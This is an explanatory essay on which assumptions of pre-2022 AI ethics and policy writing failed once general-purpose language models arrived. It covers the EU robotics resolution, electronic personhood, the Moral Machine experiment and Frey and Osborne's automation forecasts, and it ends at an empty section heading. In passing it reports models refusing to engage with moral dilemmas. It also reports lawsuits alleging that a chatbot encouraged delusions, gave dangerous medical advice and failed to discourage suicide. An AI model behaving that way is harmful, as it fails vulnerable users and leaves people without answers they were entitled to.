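# Which technological assumptions in AI ethics and policy writing before 2022 failed

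## What the earlier writing covered and how language models differed

Between about 2010 and 2021, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners published hundreds of documents on how people should build, use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Many writers had in mind a robot or a driverless car, a program that did one job, or software that banks, courts or employers used to score people. The large language models that followed are neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. They have no body, they can do many jobs, and anybody with a web browser can use one. Some of the earlier advice still works for them. Where it does not, the cause is often a hidden assumption, something its writers took for granted about the technology.

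### The documents and their period

The earlier writing includes a European Parliament resolution on civil law rules for robots, a White House report, the published principles of companies such as Google and IBM, forecasts of job losses, the European Commission's draft AI law, and research agendas for AI safety. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 84 sets of principles or guidelines, 88% of which appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. Transparency came up in 73 of the 84, fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

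A larger review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), covered 200 documents from 37 countries, 129 of them dating from 2017 to 2019. Nearly all of the 200 were guidelines without legal force. Only 111 contained an attempt to define the AI they discussed. Readers of the other 89 have to infer from the examples and recommendations what kind of machine was meant.

The period ends in 2021 because in August of that year *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. "General-purpose model" is now the more common term for much the same thing. An author who left such models out after that paper, and certainly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, had overlooked something that already existed,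 which is less forgivable than failing to foresee it in 2016. According to *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), a review of writing on systems that produce text and images, the earlier surveys of AI guidelines all came out before the excitement about such systems.

### What AI looked like to the authors

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) is a good record of how AI was seen in the mid-2010s. A panel of seventeen specialists wrote it for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running programme at Stanford University. The panel found that no "general purpose" AI existed and that each application took years of research and its own careful construction. It expected self-driving cars to become commonplace soon and to give most people their first experience of AI with a body. It thought trucks, flying vehicles and personal robots were likely to follow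 by 2030, and expected police forces to rely heavily on crime-prediction software by then. Narrow AI was also the forecast of the panel's chair, Peter Stone, who expected specialised applications to become more common and more useful by 2030, according to Robohub's news item on the study, *What artificial intelligence will look like in 2030*.

The earlier writing accurately described AI systems that were each built for one task. Image classifiers labelled pictures, and DeepMind's AlphaGo chose moves in Go. Recommendation systems ranked films or news items, and scoring systems estimated whether a borrower would repay or a patient would get worse. Industrial robots gripped and moved things, while prototype cars drove on selected roads. In each case the developer picked the task first, then gathered data or built a simulation for it, and trained a system that did nothing else. The output was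 usually a label, a number, a ranking or a movement. According to *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024), many of the design guidelines from researchers on human–computer interaction also dealt mainly with "discriminative" AI, which sorts things into classes, and did not take account of systems that produce new content.

Stanford's AI100 programme returned to the subject in September 2021. Its survey of the technology, *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?*, gave language models one subsection, alongside games, robotics, health, finance and other topics. The panel noted that several models could write news stories, poems and even computer code that readers often could not tell from human work. It also judged that the models had no deep understanding of text, and that this fundamentally limited their use in many sensitive applications. The panel conceded that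 the optimistic forecasts of fully autonomous driving had failed and that most types of robot had yet to leave the laboratory. The 2016 expectations about cars and robots were therefore already in trouble, but those about language still looked sound to people who had seen GPT-3.

### How a language model is made

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 experts wrote for governments, divides the development of a general-purpose system into stages.

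Developers first collect an enormous amount of text and filter it. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of this text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. This happens billions of times, over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips. Nobody has to label the examples, because the correct answers are already in the text. This was a large part of the breakthrough. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the cost of human labelling had put a practical limit on how much earlier systems could gain from pre-training.

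Predicting words is in a sense a single narrow task, but the training text includes translations, recipes, legal arguments, exam questions with their answers, and programs with comments on what they do. A network can complete "the French word for cheese is" only if it has picked up some French. To get better at predicting all this material, it has to learn patterns that are useful for many other tasks.

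Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Developers then combine the model with other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat page, web access and content filters. A company can also sell access to the model through a programming interface, so that other firms can build products on it, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

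These models could also do some new tasks without further training. Until 2020, even a network with broad pre-training usually needed a second round of training for each new task, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a large enough model could do without it, using OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They left the weights unchanged and put the task in the model's input, as an instruction alone, an instruction with one worked example, or an instruction with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA from the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last figure was the highest yet for any system that answered without looking things up. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests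 of reading comprehension and logical inference.

Researchers call this in-context learning. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 for it or anticipated it. The claim that nobody anticipated it is a little strong, because Brown and colleagues had seen a weak form of the ability in an earlier, smaller model and built GPT-3 to find out whether it would grow with size. Outside a small group of specialists, though, it was a capability surprise, meaning an ability that appears earlier than writers expected, or in a different form.

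People writing rules now have to account for users who can set the task themselves, in ordinary language, after the developer has released the product. Bommasani and colleagues observed that people can reason more easily about the social effects of a specific system with specific users than about those of a model that others may adapt to unforeseen uses. They also noted that when many products rest on one model, they all inherit its defects.

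### From GPT-2 to agents

The change took a few years and happened mostly in public. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but it could also answer questions, summarise, translate and show rudimentary reading comprehension without training for those tasks. OpenAI at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

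Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, most people had used language models only indirectly, through a search engine or a translation service. ChatGPT let them use one directly by typing into a web page. The leading systems at the time could not reliably pass professional licensing exams or write working software from a simple request. Three years later they could do both, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

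Developers meanwhile began to connect models to web browsers, memory and other software tools, creating AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The same assessment cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. By late 2026 agents work individually or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI alone counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

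### Embodiment, narrowness and deployment form

The assumptions that these developments put under strain fall into three groups.

Embodiment means acting through a physical body, such as a robot or a vehicle. Authors who assume an AI system has a body tend to focus on harms such as collisions and injuries, and on remedies such as machine safety and liability for damage. But a program that only writes text can also harm people by misleading or defrauding them.

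Narrowness is the expectation that developers will build and train each AI system for one task or a small set of tasks. This assumption makes rules much easier to write, because a regulator need only test how well a diagnostic tool diagnoses. With a general-purpose model, there is no such obvious limit on what to test.

Deployment form is how a system reaches people, whether as a machine, an institution's decision tool, a programming interface, downloadable weights or a public chat service. Much of the earlier writing pictured an automated decision tool that scores, ranks or classifies people so that an institution can make decisions about them. In that setting, the law can hold the institution to account, and the institution can inform the person affected. When someone asks a chatbot about a rash or a divorce, the user is also the person affected, and no institution is making a decision.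 Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, adds that conversation in ordinary language invites people to treat the output as if a person had produced it, which helps to explain why some use these systems as advisers or companions.

These three properties can vary independently. A self-driving car and a credit-scoring system each do one task, but only the car has a body. General-purpose models can also control robots, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes robotics systems among its examples of general-purpose AI, so advice about machines that move among people is still relevant.

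### Six questions for an old text

Finding an outdated picture in an old document is easy and proves little. What counts is whether the advice depended on it. Six questions bring that out:

1. What did the authors assume about the technology?
2. Did they state the assumption, or leave it hidden?
3. Was it load-bearing, so that its failure would change what the text recommends?
4. What happened to the technology?
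5. Which recommendations failed along with the assumption?
6. Which survived?

The 2016 Stanford study openly assumed that AI would remain a collection of specialised applications, and gave its reasons. General-purpose models arrived well before 2030, the year the study looked ahead to. This hardly affects the panel's main recommendations. It wanted every level of government to acquire technical expertise in AI, and it wanted more money for research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects, neither of which depends on AI being narrow. The failed assumption matters more for how the study was organised. The panel divided its subject into eight domains, such as transport, health care and education, and noted that at least sixteen American agencies governed sectors related to AI. But one model that tutors, drafts contracts and answers medical questions belongs to several of those domains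 at once, and no single sector's agency is responsible for the model itself.

### The trouble with hindsight

The warning signs were faint at the time, though they are easy to spot in hindsight. In 2019 GPT-2, the smaller predecessor of GPT-3, scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, when working from its prompt alone. A policy adviser who read that figure and kept planning for specialised systems was reasoning well from the evidence. Whether an assumption failed and whether it was reasonable when authors made it therefore need to be judged on separate grounds.

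A failed assumption also doesn't necessarily invalidate the conclusion that accompanied it. Corrêa and colleagues wrote that the growth of generative AI had made truthfulness urgent, a principle that few of their 200 documents mentioned, and that much of the guidelines' discourse was now outdated. This criticism is fair about the gap but goes too far about the principles the guidelines did contain. Klenk finds that the problems of responsibility, privacy and bias recur in generative AI, recognisably the same although they arise differently.

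The opposite error is to admire a text for lasting when it was too vague to be proved wrong. "AI should be transparent" applies equally well to a credit score, a delivery robot and a chatbot, but it doesn't specify what the maker of any of them should disclose. An analysis is durable only if it identifies a problem that is still real after the technology changes and gives guidance people can still use.

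## Robots and self-driving cars as the expected form of AI

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose legislation on robots. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. Members put their picture of AI into a legal definition and attached specific proposals to it, so a reader can check which proposals need a machine with a body.

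The European Parliament's 2017 resolution "Civil Law Rules on Robotics" opens with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the writer Karel Čapek. It goes on to cover driverless vehicles, drones, care robots, surgical robots and robotic limbs. Parliament thought the car industry needed common rules most urgently. It asked for legislation on developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, that is, to between 2027 and 2032. ChatGPT appeared less than six years into that period.

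### A legal definition of a robot

Parliament wanted common EU definitions based on five characteristics of a "smart robot":

- it gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and it analyses those data;
- it learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion);
- it has "at least a minor physical support";
- it adapts its behaviour and actions to its environment;
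- it is not alive in the biological sense.

A chatbot arguably meets all of these criteria except the third, physical support. That criterion would be pointless if the data-centre chips that run a language model counted as its physical support, because every program would then meet it. The chips also don't identify a single robot, since a provider spreads a model over many chips and runs many copies at once to answer unrelated users.

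Members did discuss software, including automated decisions about consumers and citizens. One recital concerns machines that choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, which is a fair description of an AI agent making a purchase. But most of the practical proposals were for robots. Members assumed embodiment, writing it into the definition without arguing for it.

### The register, the recorder and the licences

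Parliament proposed an EU-wide register of advanced robots, which a new EU agency might run. Under one option, each robot would have its own number, and anyone who dealt with the robot could use it to look up the fund that would pay for damage, the limits of the fund's liability and the names of its contributors. This would work for a delivery robot much as registration works for a car. But a copy of a language model may run only as long as it takes to answer a question, and numbering it would add nothing useful to the provider's name. A register of models, or of the companies that run them, would make more sense.

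The same goes for compulsory insurance, which members modelled on motor insurance. Motor insurers can spread their risk because most car accidents happen independently of one another. A developer can still buy cover, but products built on one model share its defects, so the insurer could face many claims at once, as it would after a flood.

Members also expected each robot to learn from its own experience and so become unpredictable in its own way. They proposed that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the length of the robot's training. The developer of a language model does most of the training before release, and every copy of a version starts with the same weights. That makes the trainer easier to identify than Parliament feared, although users and other companies can still give instructions that change how a copy behaves.

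The "black box" was to be a recorder inside the robot, storing data on every transaction and the logic behind its decisions. Recording is easier for hosted software than for robots, since every request and reply already passes through the provider's servers. But recording can't be enforced in the same way once people have downloaded the weights and run them on their own computers. A complete record of private conversations would also be hard to reconcile with the data minimisation that members defended elsewhere in the resolution. Members made a harder demand too, that it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form people can understand. Nobody can yet do that in full for a large neural network. A log of what the user asked and what the model answered may not show why the model gave that answer.

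The annex contained a voluntary code for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users, which were really lists of duties and permissions. Their items fare very differently when the robot is software:

- **Kill switches.** A provider can shut down a hosted model everywhere at once, which no button on a single robot can do. It has no switch for weights that it has already published.
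- **Reversible actions.** Members had moving machines in mind, but the advice also suits an agent that deletes files or makes payments.
- **Ethics review before tests involving people.** This could apply to a chatbot without much change.
- **The user's right to expect a robot to perform any task for which it was explicitly designed.** A general-purpose model has no complete list of such tasks.
- **Robots that are identifiable as robots.** This needs only a change of noun.

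### Electronic persons

The most controversial idea was one of six options that Parliament asked the Commission to study. In the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The proposal was meant to address a gap in liability law. A victim usually has to find a person or company whose act or omission caused the harm, and members feared that there might be no one to find if a robot made its own decisions. A robot with legal status could owe the compensation itself, as a company can. Members added that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

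A court could at least identify a robot "person" by its body. For a model in a data centre, the person might be a single copy, a version of the model, or the whole service. A copy that disappears at the end of a conversation is poorly suited to holding assets. Treating the whole service as the person would be redundant, because a victim can already sue the company that runs it.

Opposition came quickly, though on other grounds. In March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics signed it. They called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", according to Euronews (2018). Euronews described "plans to grant robots legal status", but Parliament had only asked for a study of the option.

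The European Parliament dropped the idea of legal personality for AI in October 2020. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, it noted that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, and that it was therefore "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". It wanted operators to be liable, including a "backend operator" who defines the technology's features and continuously supplies data and support. The scheme was to cover all operations, physical or virtual, so two years before ChatGPT it already applied to AI without a physical body. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued a month after the vote that Parliament was wrong to reject legal personality.

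From the start, the Commission was less keen than Parliament on special laws for robots. In May 2017, it answered Parliament's resolution with initiatives on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding, according to the National Law Review. One reply to Parliament's request, published in The Parliament Magazine, was that EU legislation on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. The EU never created the register of robots. In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their loss. It withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*.

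The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products did become law, and it covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product and medically recognised harm to psychological health as damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. In 2017 members had complained that the old product liability rules covered only manufacturing defects and left the victim to prove everything. They were right that the law needed changing, but the directive does not require a product to have a physical body or treat it as an electronic person.

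### The British principles and Prescott's objection

A British group had rejected robot responsibility years earlier. In September 2010 two public research funders, one for engineering and physical sciences (the EPSRC) and one for arts and humanities, brought together specialists in technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The group's five rules appeared online in 2011 and in a journal as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, set out with the original commentary. In short:

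1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents.
3. Robots are products and should be safe and secure.
4. Designers should not use the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

Like Parliament, the group pictured machines in homes, schools and hospitals, and it suggested a register like the one for cars. But its rules have lasted, partly because it addressed them to the people who design, sell and use robots. A company is responsible for a chatbot for the same reason it is responsible for a robot. The group also warned that users might make robots do things their designers had not foreseen, which happens every day with general-purpose models.

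In *Robots are not just tools*, Tony Prescott (2017), a psychologist and roboticist at the University of Sheffield, objected to the group's statement that robots are "just tools". He argued that the group had turned a fact about most robots of the day into a claim about what robots must always be. He wrote that the principles assumed "all too easily" that we know the "boundary conditions" of future robotics.

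Prescott separated what a robot is from how people see it. A robot may be a mere tool or may have significant psychological capacities, and in either case people may or may not see it as a mere tool. The British principles dealt with only one of these four combinations, in which robots are tools and people see them as tools unless a deceptive design misleads them. Prescott thought people might bond with a robot however obvious its machinery was. He pointed to a 1944 experiment in which viewers saw moving geometric shapes as characters with intentions, and to the Tamagotchi, a crude digital pet whose owners felt a strong urge to care for it.

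Prescott directed a company that developed companion robots, so he had an interest in a more favourable view of them. His argument about human behaviour doesn't depend on that interest, or on whether machines can have feelings. He suggested that he might bond with a companion robot, whatever it looked like, because it could remember their shared experiences and talk about them. Like the people he criticised, he was writing about robots, but his reasons also apply to software, since a chatbot with a memory can remember and discuss shared experiences without a body.

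### The Moral Machine

While lawyers debated who should pay for an accident, psychologists and computer scientists asked whom a driverless car should save. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) described a website that showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed and asked whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each session contained 13 accidents. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

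The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more or fewer lives, men or women, young or old, legal crossing or jaywalking, fit or less fit, and higher or lower social status. To separate their effects, the researchers calculated how much each factor changed the probability that people would spare a character, averaged over all the other factors. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

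Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference. Differences between countries were larger. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. MIT News noted that people in the "eastern" cluster, which includes many Asian countries, favoured the young less strongly. The visitors were internet volunteers, so the 40 million decisions are not a representative poll of any country.

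Awad and colleagues compared these results with the rules that the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed in 2017, which they called the only official guidance so far on such choices. Both the commission and the public put human life above animal life. The commission left open whether manufacturers might program a car to sacrifice a few people to save many, an idea that visitors to the website strongly supported. It ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, whereas the public preferred to spare children. The researchers did not say that governments should follow the survey, but they warned of a strong backlash if a car sacrificed a child.

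The experiment assumed that people would foresee the types of accident, society would settle on an answer for each, and engineers would program the answers into the car. Awad and colleagues admitted that the frequency of such dilemmas was extremely hard to estimate, but they thought this made no difference because, however rare the cases were, "we need to agree beforehand on how they should be solved". The website told its visitors who would die, how old they were and whether they were executives or homeless, whereas a car would have to work this out from its sensors in the moment before impact. It was therefore doubtful, even for cars, that engineers most needed a table of moral choices.

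### How values enter a language model

The picture is wrong in a more basic way for language models, because users can raise any moral question and nobody can list the cases beforehand. Developers influence the answers only indirectly, through training. Some also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI (October 2026), in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

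Some rules are still agreed in advance, since OpenAI sets firm boundaries. But the Model Spec describes the behaviour that developers are aiming for, which training may or may not produce. A model does not look up its answers there, as the imagined car would have done in its table.

Researchers have since given language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) tested four models, including GPT-4. The models broadly shared the human preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising than people. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) tested 52 models, most of them on 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each. They made every model choose between two outcomes and used the original experiment's averaging method. Among models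 with downloadable weights, larger ones came closer to human choices.

Updating a model did not reliably bring its preferences into line with people's. Two early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, scoring −0.7 on a scale where humans scored 0.1. The next version favoured pedestrians, with a score of 0.7. It seems unlikely that anyone at Google decided on this reversal, and even less likely that there was a public debate about it. A car maker that had programmed its cars' preferences in a table would have known when it changed them.

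Other work supports this. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to engage with the dilemmas because of built-in safety mechanisms. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes models' moral decisions as "brittle and inconsistent". The dilemmas are forced choices about imaginary crashes, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto's models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would act, and even weaker evidence of how a car would drive. They do show that moral preferences can appear in a system, and change, without anyone programming them one by one.

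The Moral Machine paper by Awad and colleagues argued that neither engineers nor ethicists should settle a machine's principles alone, because the public has to live with those principles. This argument still holds, and it applies at least as much to a company's document about how a model should talk to more than a billion people.

### Attachment and deceptive design

Parliament's resolution contained a warning that also applies to AI without a robot body. Members asked for special attention to emotional connections between humans and robots, particularly among children, the elderly and people with disabilities, and to the serious emotional or physical effects of such attachment. The British group had worried that once a user was attached to a robot toy, the manufacturer might claim that the toy had needs or desires and charge the family for them.

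Chatbots have made the warning urgent. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after a suit by Florida in June, and the company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states' claims are allegations, and they concern more than attachment, but they describe serious harm to vulnerable people through conversation alone, which an inspection for physical hazards would miss.

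The European Parliament noted a trend towards self-diagnosis "using a mobile robot" and wanted doctors to be trained to deal with patients who had diagnosed themselves. Patients now use chatbots for this, but the advice about training doctors still makes sense.

The demand for honesty about machines is now law in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, providers must make sure that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explains that the duty covers chatbots, voice assistants, AI agents, companion devices and humanoid robots. The rule depends on direct interaction with a person, so it applies whether or not the system has a body.

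Such a rule protects people who would otherwise be deceived. It does much less for those who know they are talking to software and become attached anyway, as Prescott expected people would. The other half of the British principle, the ban on exploiting vulnerable users, is more useful to them. Applying that ban requires judging how the product affects people over weeks or months, and a notice on the first screen can't replace that judgment. The EU's new product liability rules may help, since they allow claims for recognised psychological harm.

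### Robots in late 2026

Robots are arriving, but later than many writers expected. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but driverless cars are far less common than the 2016 Stanford panel predicted. Humanoid robots in factories are at the trial stage. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

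General-purpose language models are less dependable at controlling robots. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, failed in 39 of 100 test episodes, a rate that would be alarming for a robot working at a hospital bedside.

Parliament was therefore wrong about AI in general and early about robots. Its advice on testing machines in real streets, training surgeons and keeping human contact in care may matter more in the 2030s than it did in 2017. But many of the robots in use then will probably not be individuals shaped by their own experience and trainers, as members imagined. If a thousand robots run the same model, one faulty update can change the behaviour of all of them overnight. A register with a number for each machine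 would help an injured person find the owner, but to find the cause, investigators would also need to know which version of the model the robot was running that day.

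## Forecasts of which jobs machines would take

Driverless cars also figured in the period's best-known forecast about work. Frey and Osborne's working paper *The Future of Employment* (2013), published as a journal article in 2017, estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations that computers and robots could take over in "perhaps a decade or two". By August 2019 the study had more than 4,100 citations, and other researchers had applied its scores for occupations to countries including Germany, Japan and South Africa, as Coelli and Borland (2019) noted in *Behind the headline number*.

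Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne invited this misreading by also writing that computers were likely to replace the highest-scoring occupations "relatively soon".

The 2013 study was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do, and therefore about whose tasks they would affect. Its forecasts about jobs are harder to judge, because a job can survive even when a machine can do some or all of its tasks. A shop may keep its cashiers long after a machine could replace them, and accountants may keep their jobs after software has taken over half of what they do.

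### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

Economists had earlier divided work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine ones, and had found that computers mostly took over the routine kind. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had made this division out of date, because programs could now find patterns in data without a programmer writing every rule. In their view machines could already do almost any task for which enough data existed, unless it ran into one of three engineering bottlenecks:

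- **Perception and manipulation:** recognising and handling irregular objects, especially in cluttered places such as homes.
- **Creative intelligence:** coming up with ideas or works that are both new and valuable.
- **Social intelligence:** negotiating, persuading and caring for people.

They went from these bottlenecks to a percentage in five steps.

1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what each job involves and demands.
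2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if the best existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Thirty-seven got a 1.
3. For every occupation they took nine O*NET scores to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working positions stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
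4. They trained a classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to give all 702 a probability of automation.
5. They added up the workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

Frey and Osborne chose a Gaussian process classifier, which gives similar occupations similar probabilities. From an occupation's nine scores it estimates a number, *f*, which is higher the more the occupation resembles those with a label of 1. It then converts *f* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*f*), so an *f* of 0 gives 0.5 and an *f* of 2 gives 0.88. The classifier can also capture combinations of scores, such as when one score matters only if another is high.

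To check the method, the researchers trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good result, but it only means that the nine scores could reproduce the researchers' opinions, which nobody could yet check.

Some of the labels were doubtful. The group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although, as Coelli and Borland point out, O*NET lists interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is doing among their tasks. Some of the final probabilities also contradicted the labels. The group had labelled waiters and waitresses as not automatable, but their final probability of automation was 0.94.

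The share of workers counted as high risk also depended heavily on the cut-off. When Coelli and Borland lowered the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5, the share rose to 64%, and when they raised it to 0.9, the share fell to 31%.

### Why writers looked safe

Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of computerisation at 0.99 for telemarketers, 0.98 for models, 0.94 for paralegals and 0.79 for heavy truck drivers. Their estimates were much lower for graphic designers (0.082), mathematicians (0.047), application software developers (0.042) and writers (0.038). The average ability scores for each risk group show where the difference came from. A higher score means that the job demands more of the ability.

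| O*NET score | Low-risk occupations | Medium-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |

If clumsy robots were holding automation back, jobs that need skilled hands should have ranked as safer. They ranked as riskier, a problem that Coelli and Borland traced to the manually assigned labels. Jobs therefore ranked as safe almost entirely because of the creative and social bottlenecks, and the ranking relied on the assumption that these would last. If machines learned to write and converse, the jobs ranked safest would lose their main protection.

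Frey and Osborne did give reasons for these bottlenecks. They thought that producing novelty was easy and that the hard part of creativity was stating human values clearly enough to put them into a program. On social skills, they pointed to annual contests in which no chatbot had yet convinced the judges that it was human. They attributed this failure to chatbots' lack of common sense, which people have but find hard to articulate.

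Both arguments rest on the assumption that someone must spell out the knowledge before a machine can use it. A language model learns much of it from text, and its developers then reward it for answers that people prefer, so nobody has to define a good joke. In a 2024 experiment, people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 at least as funny as jokes by humans, according to *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

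Frey and Osborne came close to seeing this in 2013. Discussing software engineers, they wrote that large databases of code might let algorithms learn to write programs, and that the work "may soon largely be computerisable". The forecast was very good, but none of the nine scores measured how much material a machine could learn from. The scores did include originality, which software development requires, so the job was rated one of the safest in America.

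### What the authors took back in 2023

Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated how far automation would soon reach. They conceded that AI could now replace people in many virtual settings, making any task that a person can do remotely potentially automatable, and that it could also do creative work that recombines existing ideas.

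They kept the rest of their forecast, in which humans would still handle relationships that depend on meeting in person and physical work in unpredictable places, where a mistake can kill someone. They still doubted that AI could make conceptual leaps, and thought it might write another Batman plot but not Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*.

The reappraisal made a new assumption, that language models might already be close to the limit of what they could do. Frey and Osborne argued that developers had already used a large part of the internet as training data, and that poor AI-written text would increasingly contaminate the rest. They added that many people expected progress in chips to slow by about 2025, that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and that nobody had shown the business would be profitable. In a shorter article, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of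 the latest Generative AI*, Frey and Osborne (2023) also cited the cost of energy. They called generative AI "not yet an automation technology", since a person still had to prompt it and then select, check and edit the output.

Progress in AI sped up just when Frey and Osborne expected it to level off. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of the length of tasks that leading models can finish in half of their attempts. That length has doubled roughly every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. Agents now carry out long series of steps between human instructions.

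Frey and Osborne had made an exception for "major breakthroughs", and models that reason at length before they answer may count as one. If so, their argument technically holds, but the exception would not have helped a union or a school that read the article in 2023 and planned for a plateau.

Their doubt about conceptual leaps has held up no better. In 2013 they rated mathematicians as safe because the job involves developing new principles. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

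The claims about physical work and workplaces have held up much better, and humanoid robots are still on trial in factories. But few jobs in the 2013 ranking were rated safe because they needed perception and manipulation, which contributed less to safe ratings than the other bottlenecks did.

### Which tasks AI affects

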